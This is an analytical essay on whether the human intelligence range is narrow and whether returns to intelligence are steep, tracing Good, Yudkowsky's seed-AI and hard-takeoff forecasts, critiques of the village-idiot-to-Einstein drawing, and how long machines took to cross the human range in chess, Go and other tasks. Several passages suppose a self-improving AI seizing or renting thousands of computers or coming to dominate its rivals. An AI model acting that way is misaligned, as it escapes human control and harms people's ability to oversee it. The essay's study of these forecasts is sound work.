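# The claim that the human intelligence range is narrow and that returns to intelligence are steep

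## The two premises and the argument built on them

Two claims about intelligence recur in early writing on machine superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than the best human minds. The first is that the range of human intelligence is narrow, so that slow learners and great physicists sit close together on a scale wide enough to include animals and possible machines. The second is that returns to intelligence are steep, meaning that a gain in ability brings a more than proportional gain in what a mind can achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky made both central to his work at the Singularity Institute, a small American research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used them to predict that AI would pass from weak to superhuman with little warning, and that the first system to do so could soon outmatch everyone else.

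### From Good's machine to hard takeoff

The forecast dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing remarked that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, as recorded in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, explained how this could happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control",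 a condition that quotations of the passage often omit. Good thought it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

Good's paper already contains rough forms of both premises. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good replied that one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost, which makes the human range narrow when measured in money. For returns, he used an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested a value of one "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine, though he allowed that the value could be negative. Neither figure is based on a measurement. The explosion also does not follow from the definition alone,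 because a machine that can design a better one may design only a slightly better one, and slowly. It depends as well on how much further improvement each improvement produces, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later named the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

A seed AI is an early AI that can improve its own design and so grow into a far more capable one. Yudkowsky assumed this route in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) and worked it out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He observed that human culture accumulates quickly because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed essentially the same. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, a seed AI would rewrite its own code and become a better programmer, which would let it write still better code. He did not claim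 that this would be quick from the start, since human programmers would do nearly all the work while the AI was weak. After that, progress would depend on whether each improvement revealed enough new ones for the AI to reach the next stage.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far above it within hours, days or weeks. A soft takeoff, as the wiki page *AI Takeoff* defines it, lasts years or decades. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from two equations. A constant investment yields steady growth, y = mt, while an investment that grows with its own proceeds obeys dy/dt = my, whose solution is the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall, because its improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to accelerate rapidly, rather than follow that curve neatly. It would improve at a pace people could follow only under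 an exactly right law of diminishing returns. He added that an AI's ability could also jump without recursive self-improvement, for instance if it seized or rented thousands of times more computers.

One reader objected under the post that m can take any value. With m at 0.1 a year, ability doubles in about seven years; with m at 10 a year, it doubles in about twenty-five days. The equation has no threshold that separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky told another reader that the human timescale is a small target, and that a process of this kind will most likely miss it by being either faster or slower. The reader replied that the process would not start out independent of human timescales, since people would do the early work on the AI and would go on making its parts for some time. This reply seems fair. It does not show that takeoff would be slow, but it does mean that estimates of speed have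 to rest on evidence about m and about bottlenecks, the steps that extra intelligence does not speed up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Yudkowsky's long debate on the matter with the economist Robin Hanson.

### What each premise contributes

The case for a narrow human range came from evolutionary biology. Complex organs need many genes working together. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a whole eye. So the genes for any complex machinery must be nearly universal within a species, and the differences between people must be comparatively minor. In 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that AI research should focus on the complexity that separates a human from an amoeba, not the "surface variation" that makes one human slightly smarter than another. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for *Global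 Catastrophic Risks*, described the entire range from village idiot to Einstein as "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human. He also drew this comparison as a diagram.

People often make another argument alongside this one. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if AI reached the human level and then stayed there, since humans are merely the first species clever enough to wonder about it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also starts from the premise that human intelligence is nothing special, but concludes that there is no reason to treat it as the tipping point where runaway growth begins. Both arguments can be right, but neither is evidence about how wide the human range is, because an AI can cross a very wide range without pausing in it.

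Yudkowsky argued for steep returns to intelligence by comparing species. Chimpanzees do not run companies, and mice do not use money. He argued that wealth, weapons and social skill all come from brains, and he called intelligence "the foundation of human power". The gaps between these species are enormous, so the comparison is a poor guide to what the next small gain beyond the best human would bring.

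If the human range is narrow, there is little time between an AI that nobody fears and one that nobody can match, so a government that waits for clear evidence will act too late. Steep returns turn a small lead in ability into a large lead in results, which would let whoever holds that lead, whether a company or the AI itself, dominate.

Either premise can hold without the other. A program learning noughts and crosses can go from hopeless to perfect in an afternoon, but the returns are small, because a perfect player can only draw against any careful child. Conversely, AI might take forty years to go from the level of a weak engineer to beyond the best one, while each step multiplied its owner's income. Everyone would see the change coming, but a small lead would still be worth a fortune.

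### Distance, and the scales that measure it

"Distance" between minds has several meanings, and it is easy to prove something about one and conclude something about another.

Design distance is how differently two minds are built, regardless of what they can do. Yudkowsky was referring to this when he wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Performance distance is how far apart two minds score on a stated task, in stated units. A pocket calculator and a clerk have almost nothing in common as designs but give the same sums, while two sisters with very similar brains may be a chess grandmaster and a beginner. Development effort is the research, data and computing needed to get a machine from one level to another. Time can be measured in two ways. Crossing time is the calendar time between the first machine at the low end of the human range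 and the first machine above the top. Training time is how long one system takes to learn to go from the low end to above the top in a single run. Researchers might need thirty years to get a machine past the best humans at some task, and a later system might then learn the whole task overnight.

The argument from shared genes supports the claim that people differ little in design. Concluding that machines will cross the human range quickly also requires assuming that small differences in design make small differences in performance, that machines can cover those differences with little effort, and that little effort takes little time. Any of these assumptions could be false. The one about effort seems especially weak, because a change that took evolution only a few genes may be very hard to make in a machine built differently, or may take no effort at all.

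Width also depends on the scale. Some scales give only an order. Places in a race, for example, show who came first but not by how much. On other scales, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing throughout. A scale with a true zero, such as the number of problems solved, also supports ratios, so "twice as much" makes sense. Test-makers build IQ from people's standing relative to other people, so equal differences in IQ need not mean equal differences in intelligence, and IQ has no settled meaning for an amoeba or for a machine far above every human. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) therefore distinguishes "numerical intelligence", a score of the IQ kind, from what people would intuitively regard as intelligence. The passage puts the amoeba, the village idiot and Einstein in order, but calling the gap between the last two a small dot requires a unit, which the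 passage doesn't give.

The choice of unit can also make the same data look steep or flat. Suppose successive versions of a translation program get 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of sentences right. Progress seems to be slowing if we measure it in percentage points, since the gain falls from nine to 0.9, but the number of sentences per error rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Walsh makes the general point against talk of exponential growth in intelligence, noting that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some units are still better than others. Sentences per error, for example, is close to what matters to someone who must correct the translations by hand. But a claim that the human range is narrow, or that returns are steep, has no definite meaning unless it specifies the task and the unit.

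### Returns in two steps

"Returns to intelligence" conflates two relationships. The first is how much more able a system becomes with more computing power, data or research. The second is how much greater ability increases results such as wins, income, discoveries or control.

Returns can have quite different shapes. In the hard-takeoff post, Yudkowsky reports an observation by Michael Vassar, a fellow participant in these debates, that people seem to rise steadily in chess rank with hours of study, whereas a search program needs exponentially more computing for the same climb. His explanation was that people learn the regularities of the game while the program searches through its raw possibilities. For an AI somewhere in between, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might yield only ten times the speed of improvement. Walsh doubts that hardware alone would achieve even that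 much, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. He also warns against confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it, which is what a seed AI needs.

The return on resources depends on how much ability they add and how much that ability improves results. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of ability, a sharply diminishing return. If each unit of ability doubles results, ten times the resources produces twice the results. If each unit multiplies results by ten, results grow in proportion to resources. If each unit multiplies them by a hundred, ten times the resources produces a hundred times the results. Evidence that AI needs ever more computing for each advance therefore doesn't settle whether the spending pays off, and neither does evidence that able people earn a great deal.

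Four shapes of return recur in these debates. The invented figures below give the result at each level of ability.

| Ability | Steep | Proportional | Diminishing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 17.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 18.75 | 100 |

In the diminishing column, each gain is half the one before, so the result never reaches 20 however far ability rises. Walsh applies the same series to a self-improving AI, which could improve forever without exceeding twice its starting intelligence. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that deeper scientific understanding requires increasingly specialised knowledge, so even rapidly improving systems might progress slowly. In the threshold column, extra ability adds nothing up to a point and is then decisive. Yudkowsky expected a threshold of this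 sort at the point where an AI becomes able to do AI theory as human researchers do.

Returns to intelligence may change shape along the scale. They could be steep between ape and human but flat above the best human, if some limit lies close by. Walsh grants that there is no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but adds that there is little reason to think the limit is far off.

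### An invented example

Suppose the best AI gains one unit of ability a month, and all units are the same size. If the human range is 2 units wide, a system that matches the least able people on January 1 passes the most able at the start of March. If the range is 60 units wide, this takes five years, and employers, schools and legislatures can observe the change as it happens.

If a rival is three months behind and the human range is 2 units wide, the leading system passes every human before the rival's system reaches the least able one. If the range is 60 units wide, both systems are inside it together for 57 months. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how results scale with ability, not on the width of the range. If results double with each unit of ability, a three-unit lead gives the leader eight times the rival's results. If results are proportional to ability, and the least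 able human counts as 100 units, a leader at 103 gets 3 per cent more than a rival at 100.

A seed AI would disrupt the steady pace of one unit a month. If the monthly gain doubles every month, from 1 unit to 2 to 4 and so on, the total after six months is 63, so the AI crosses the 60-unit range in less than six months instead of five years. A hard takeoff therefore does not strictly need a narrow human range. It could also happen if gains in ability sped up further improvement enough, and the forecast would then depend on the returns to research.

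## The line from village idiot to Einstein

Most people who know the claim that the human range is narrow know it from a drawing of a horizontal line with marks for a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein. All four marks are near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right of Einstein. Yudkowsky used the drawing in lectures and in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*.

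### From an arrow to a picture

Before the drawing appeared, Yudkowsky had already turned the idea into a forecast in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He argued that people who take the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of intelligence regard everything below the idiot as simply dumb. They imagine AI's level as an arrow creeping along the line, and they stay calm because the machine still cannot speak fluently or write a scientific paper. In his scenario, the arrow then moves from below the idiot to above Einstein in perhaps a month. He did not expect events to happen exactly like this, because he did not expect self-improvement to move the arrow at a steady speed. But later in the chapter he listed the small gap between the idiot and Einstein among his reasons for fearing a sudden jump.

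The observers in this story are surprised even though the arrow moves at the same pace as before, because they notice it only when it reaches the part of the line they care about. Whether it gets from the village idiot to Einstein in a month depends entirely on how short that gap is compared with the distance the arrow has already covered.

The 2008 essay contrasts Yudkowsky's line with two others. The first, the scale of everyday life, runs from the village idiot to Einstein, because people socialize only with other people. The researcher Carl Shulman had noticed the second among academics who discussed human enhancement. It evenly spaces a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein, so even the enhanced human ranks below Einstein.

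The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's version of the line at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. At twelve he had read about the Jupiter Brain, an imagined computer the size of a planet, and he placed minds of that kind on the right side of the line. He admitted that this was generalising from fiction.

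Hofstadter may have had something else in mind. How much room there is above Einstein is a separate question from how far Einstein is from the village idiot. A planet-sized computer at the far right of the line would squeeze all the other marks together, including the mouse. It therefore cannot show that the idiot is closer to Einstein than to the chimp, and the forecast of a quick crossing depends on that.

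Later versions vary the comparison. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 restatement, compares the gap between Einstein and the village idiot with the gap between the idiot and a mouse, which is a safer comparison than one with a chimp. It treats the human level as an accident of slow neurons and narrow birth canals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the drawing to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that building a machine as clever as the village idiot would almost certainly be harder and take longer than improving it until it was far cleverer than anyone. He compared machine progress to a train that may rush through Humanville Station without slowing down.

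### Four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. All human brains share one design.
2. So the design distance between any two people is small.
3. So the performance distance between them is small, and the human range is narrow.
4. So an AI that reaches the bottom of the range will soon pass the top.

The argument from shared genes supports the first step well, and the essay adds that Einstein and the idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The second step follows, though a list of shared organs is a loose measure of similarity. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that test its brain would count as similar to Einstein's too. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that the idiot's brain is much more like Einstein's than like a chimp's, which is surely right. He says the human brain is three times the size of a chimp's, and the human prefrontal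 cortex about six times.

The third step does not follow, and Yudkowsky's own chapter contains a counterexample. He argues that a gradual enlargement of the hominid brain, under fairly steady selection, led to a sudden and enormous gain in what hominids could do. If a modest change in design can produce the difference in ability between chimps and people who build skyscrapers, a smaller change might also produce a large difference between the village idiot and a physicist.

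The fourth step also does not follow from the third. A narrow range helps an AI cross it quickly only if its developers keep making progress at about their earlier pace. They may slow down, because a change that is small in a brain may be hard to make in an AI.

A defender of the drawing can make a better argument than the original by dropping the third step, the claim that people perform alike, and going directly from the second to the fourth. Einstein and the idiot may perform very differently, but if only minor adjustments separate them, engineers should still need only minor adjustments to get from one to the other.

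### Broken parts

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the likely course of AI, gives the best answer to this version in *The range of human intelligence*. New harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and some of them impair the brain. Selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more damage than others. How widely people differ depends on the mutation rate, the average harm per mutation and the strength of selection against it, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

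Suppose, for illustration, that each child has an average of one new mutation that impairs the brain, and that each such mutation reduces the number of surviving offspring by 1 per cent. Selection then removes mutations as fast as new ones arise once the average person carries 100. Chance produces a standard deviation of about 10 around this average, so nearly everyone carries between 70 and 130. If each mutation reduces ability by 1 per cent, a person with 70 is about 1.8 times as able as a person with 130 (0.99^70 divided by 0.99^130). If each reduces it by 2 per cent, the ratio is about 3.4. These ratios do not depend on how long engineers would take to improve on an undamaged brain.

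AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random part of a machine. Doing so often makes the machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Brain-dead people often have much the same brain architecture as living people, but nobody would conclude that engineers could easily get from an AI at a dead person's level to one at a living person's level.

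The argument also weakens one reason to expect slow progress. If damage would produce wide differences between people anyway, those differences are not evidence that machines will take a long time to get from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. AI Impacts accepts this, and bases its doubts about a quick crossing on the record of machines, mainly in board games, where crossing the human range usually took decades.

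The broken-parts account does not easily explain uneven talents. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general impairments, such as poor connections between brain regions or inefficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Yet some people are brilliant in several fields and bad at mathematics. Scores on different mental tests are correlated, but less strongly among people with exceptional abilities. Mutations that harm particular circuits could explain such cases, but then the human range would be wide for some tasks and narrow for others, depending on which circuits a task uses and how easily mutations damage them.

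### Learning and competence

Matthew Barnett combined the broken-parts account with a second idea in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He argued that people in this debate confuse the ability to learn with competence already acquired. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could easily beat Barnett at chess while blindfolded, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with someone who had practised as long. Barnett expected differences in learning ability to be fairly small, and he attributed the rest to damage. If someone breaks a different part in each of a hundred identical machines, some will stop, others will slow down and a few will work as before.

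Several readers thought he had this backwards. One suggested that trained plumbers may all do the job about equally well and differ mainly in how quickly they learned it. Barnett replied that plumbing has a low skill ceiling, and that large differences remain among trained players of a game such as chess. Another reader objected that some people struggle for years to read or to add. Attributing their difficulty to a broken part may explain why they learn slowly, but it doesn't narrow the human range of learning ability. This objection seems right, and Barnett later weakened his claim to say that learning rates are very unequal, but less so than performance on learned tasks. Testing even the weaker claim would require measurements of both learning rate and performance on the same tasks, and the two sides mostly traded plausible examples.

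The distinction is easier to see in machines, because a machine can train quickly even if it learns little from each example. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed a hundred million games to reach his level, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. That is about two thousand times as many, but the difference mattered little because a computer can play games so quickly.

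### How wide the range looks on a scale

AI Impacts argues that on the tasks people care about, the human range is wide compared with the space below it. At almost any task, some people fail completely, and the group's impression is that others perform at every level between them and the world champion. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Physical abilities vary a good deal too. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their legs have the same basic structure.

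Another common argument lists things that most people could never do, such as discovering general relativity before 1920 or solving a famous open problem. This is circular because people choose examples at the limit of human ability, where nearly everyone would fail however narrow the human range was. In the discussion that followed his essay in 2008, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint that Einstein will of course score far above everyone else on a scale that counts how often a mind has invented general relativity.

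In the same discussion he conceded that his drawing is less obviously right about what minds accomplish than about the effort needed to design them. But he wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments. A copy of Einstein locked in an asylum at 23 would have the same brain as the original but discover much less. He also imagined a virus that killed so many clever people that the IQ distribution moved down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. The example shows why it is risky to infer ability from a person's job, but it leaves open how much physics the new physicists would do.

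David Wechsler, after whom the standard adult intelligence tests are named, had studied the human range more systematically in 1935. He took capacities that have a natural unit, such as running speed, and compared the best person in a thousand with the worst. The best were often only two or three times as good. This is the strongest evidence for a narrow range, and it avoids the charge of circularity because Wechsler didn't choose capacities that only a genius has. But a cut-off at one in a thousand leaves out people as exceptional as Einstein. Differences in simple capacities can also multiply. If some kind of work depends on three capacities whose effects multiply, a person who is 2.5 times as good at each will produce nearly sixteen times as much.

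An experiment on learning shows how much the distances on the line depend on the arithmetic used to calculate them. In the oddity problem, an animal or person sees several objects and must pick the odd one out. A participant in an online debate about the drawing cited the following numbers of trials from a 1960s psychology paper. The last column converts them into speeds.

| Learners | Trials needed to learn the task | Tasks learned per 1,000 trials |
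|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 | 0.68 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 | 0.76 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 | 1.32 |
| Best humans | 138 | 7.25 |

The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children. The gap between monkeys and children is therefore larger by subtraction, as the drawing would suggest. The gap among humans is much larger by division, because the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many trials as the children, who needed 5.5 times as many as the best humans. The gap among humans is also larger by subtraction if chimpanzees replace the monkeys, because chimpanzees needed only 550 more trials than the children. If speed is the measure, the gap among humans is more than nine times the gap between monkeys and children, even by subtraction.

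All of these calculations are correct, so which one to use depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose developers build a machine that starts at the monkeys' level, and each year they cut the number of trials it needs by 100. It takes about seven years to match the children and another six to match the best humans. If they instead halve the number each year, it takes just under a year to match the children and another two and a half to match the best humans. We can't tell from the experiment which pattern AI will follow. The evidence also comes from one paper about one task, and it compares the best humans with small children rather than with the least able adults.

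Comparisons of brains are ambiguous in the same way. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, discussed several in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). The encephalisation quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The chimp figure is five times the mouse figure, and the human figure is only three times the chimp figure, but the difference between humans and chimps is 5 points, compared with 2 between chimps and mice. Among 46 adult men in one sample, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 is not much smaller than the difference of 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimp's. Alexander treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

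He was trying to reconcile the drawing, which he had once found convincing, with the slow progress of game-playing programs. The mutation argument wasn't enough for him, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered whether people might play chess with brains that evolved for other work. A child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will be very slow. If chess is similar, the worst human players might play about as badly as anyone can, and the human range would be wide at chess but narrow at things that brains evolved to do. Self-driving cars seemed to count against this, because driving relies on sight and movement, which brains did evolve to handle, yet in 2017 the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and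 the best.

Alexander also considered that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance lands in between. This is surely true of many systems, but he found it odd that the total lands inside the human range so often. One of his readers offered a good explanation. People arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

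Hofstadter's view seemed to Alexander to fit the data best. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would be so far above other animals that harmful mutations could make human intelligence vary widely and still leave nearly everyone above the chimp. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimp's level and kept up the same pace, it would match the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty. The scores are invented, but they show how people with nearly identical brains could differ widely in intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein.

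Alexander found little reassurance in the idea that the human range is wide. If evolution got from apes to Einstein in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He saw little sign of such easy scaling in the AI of 2017, when improving chess programs and self-driving cars took a lot of work, but he thought it might begin only after some critical point.

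Both premises also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose one physicist produces a hundred times as much as another. We can score their intelligence as nearly equal, at 102 and 100, and say that each extra point multiplies output by ten, or we can score it at 100 and 1 and say that output is proportional to intelligence. Both descriptions fit the same facts. The productivity of geniuses is therefore evidence for steep returns only if we have an independent reason to think that geniuses are just slightly more intelligent than their colleagues.

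One such reason might be the size of the physical change that makes a genius. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* compares people 5.4 and 6.4 standard deviations above the average. The difference between them probably comes from slightly better settings of the same brain design, but the post treats the difference in ability as large. According to the post, doubling the training computation of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, probably wouldn't take it from great physics professor to Einstein. If so, either learning speeds up sharply near the level of genius, or brains gain more from small changes than transformers do. In the first case, an AI might spend years inside a wide human range and then leave it very quickly. The evidence is thin because such geniuses are rare and their fame depends partly on having worked on the right problem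 at the right time.

### If there is no single line

Each of these comparisons uses one task or one stand-in for intelligence. The drawing, however, requires a single quantity that mice, people and planet-sized computers have in different amounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such quantity exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Possible goals and environments vary enormously, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or to decide how much each type should count. Someone could still construct an index that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally reasonable index would give a very different number.

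Suppose an AI scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at driving, while a person scores 50 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the AI leads by 55 to 50. If driving counts three times as much as mathematics, the person leads by 50 to 37.5. The positions on Yudkowsky's line also depend on how abilities are weighted. On a scale that gives most weight to recognising objects and finding one's way, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all close together. On a scale of language, the two humans are close together and the chimp is well behind. On a scale of theoretical physics, the chimp and the village idiot both score zero and Einstein scores far higher.

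One reply is that human abilities are correlated, so a single IQ score can predict performance on many different tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that such scores may track something more general in people, but argue that a correlation within one species does not carry over to other kinds of minds. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not show that they can cope with the range of situations that a person with the same score can. That seems right, but it does not rule out every ranking. A mind that outperforms another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and some pairs come close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure.

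If they are right, each task has its own human range, with its own width and crossing time. Asking whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein or to the chimp then makes sense only for a particular task. Claims about chess ratings or the oddity problem still make sense, and so does the claim that machines could do far better than Einstein, since it too can refer to particular tasks.

Yudkowsky's warning about complacent observers also still holds, but for a different reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be far better than people at some things and worse at others that people find easy. They think this is much more likely than a machine that surpasses people at virtually everything. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect an AI that behaves just like a human to arrive before superintelligence does. Such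 an observer might see a system mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle and conclude that it was nowhere near human intelligence, but that would follow only if all abilities lay on one line.

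## How long machines took to cross the human range in board games

Board games are the best place to measure a human range and the time machines took to cross it. Programs have played them since the 1950s, often against people, and chess players from novices to champions share one scale of strength, the Elo rating. The scale turns the gap between two players' ratings into a forecast of their results. For a player whose rating is D points above an opponent's,

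expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to about 0.76. A lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, so the stronger player scores ten for every one that the weaker player scores. Each further 400 points multiplies these odds by ten.

AI Impacts puts a chess beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the world champion's at about 2,800. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by 10, so the 2,000-point gap gives the champion odds of 100,000 to 1. Nobody has played enough games to check that figure directly. It comes from combining smaller rating gaps between players close enough in strength that each sometimes wins or draws.

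### Decades on the calendar

Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, or about 37 points a year, according to a graph that AI Impacts took from a 2002 article. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years because it starts at a lower rating and ends later. It counts from 1957, when the first program able to play a complete game appeared, which the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human had held. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

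The low end of this record is weak because AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Better data begin in 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list opened with a machine rated 1,631. Using the same list, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the year machines passed the best humans at 2005. Even at this faster pace of nearly 60 points a year, machines took 21 years to gain the roughly 1,200 points needed to pass the best humans.

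For draughts, AI Impacts first counted from 1952, when a program could challenge a respectable amateur, to 1994, when the program Chinook reached world class. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) moves the start to about 1956, which shortens the crossing to about 38 years. Both dates are uncertain. In 1962 the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players, though he had not yet won a state title. In 1994 Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title only because cancer forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no player, however intelligent, can force a win against perfect play.

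Go took at least as long, but the pace was much less even. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range, passing beginners by 1987 and the best players in 2017. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the best program of 1997 needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol four games to one.

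*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rates the AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739, a gain of 595 points in about half a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. At that rate, gaining 595 points would take seven years. The comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings come from different methods. Still, AlphaGo's climb is the part of the board-game record that best fits Yudkowsky's forecast, because a program beat a world champion only months after one first beat a professional.

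### Whether games are typical

The video game StarCraft resembles the board games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, judges that programs could beat a novice from the game's release in 1998. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who placed thirteenth in that season's championship circuit. How AlphaStar's skill compares with a human's depends partly on whether it may issue commands faster than human hands can. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reports that AlphaStar could beat 99.8 per cent of players in October 2019. It still could not beat the other 0.2 per cent, so the full crossing time was more than 21 years.

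Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye is a skill that doctors use at work. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a diagnostician catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Across the studies collected in Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, fourteen eye doctors averaged 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The first algorithm, in 1996, had 88.4 per cent sensitivity and 83.5 per cent specificity. It caught more disease than the average doctor, but it raised false alarms in 16.5 per cent of healthy cases, against the doctors' 5 per cent. In late 2016 a Google algorithm reached 97.5 per cent sensitivity and 93.4 per cent specificity, on a par with the eight doctors in its test.

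Johnson estimates that algorithms took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates are twenty years apart. Those twenty years also cover only the top of the human range, since the first algorithm was already close to the doctors. Success on test images also did not guarantee that a system would work well in clinics. A system in Thailand matched specialists in live screening but rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images as too poor to read, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

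Programs crossed the human range faster in recognising everyday objects, taking about three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that they passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015. In the best-known test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. The human scores come from very few people. The untrained score is the median error rate of five volunteers, 19 per cent, and the trained score is the error rate of a single practised annotator, 5.1 per cent. Someone who trained at ImageNet for years, which nobody does, might do much better.

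| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level to the top of the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | Over 21 years |
| ImageNet | At least 14 years | 3 years |

In the four games, programs reached the level of human beginners early on and then took decades to cross the human range. On ImageNet, image classifiers spent much longer below the human range than inside it, as Yudkowsky's drawing would suggest. This difference fits the idea that people vary less at things their brains evolved to do.

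Competitive games may also be unusual because people like games that reward practice. A reader made this point in a comment on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, and asked how quickly machines would cross the human range if they differed in general ability and had equal practice, or none. The board-game record does not show this, because nearly all the programs in it could play only the game they were written for.

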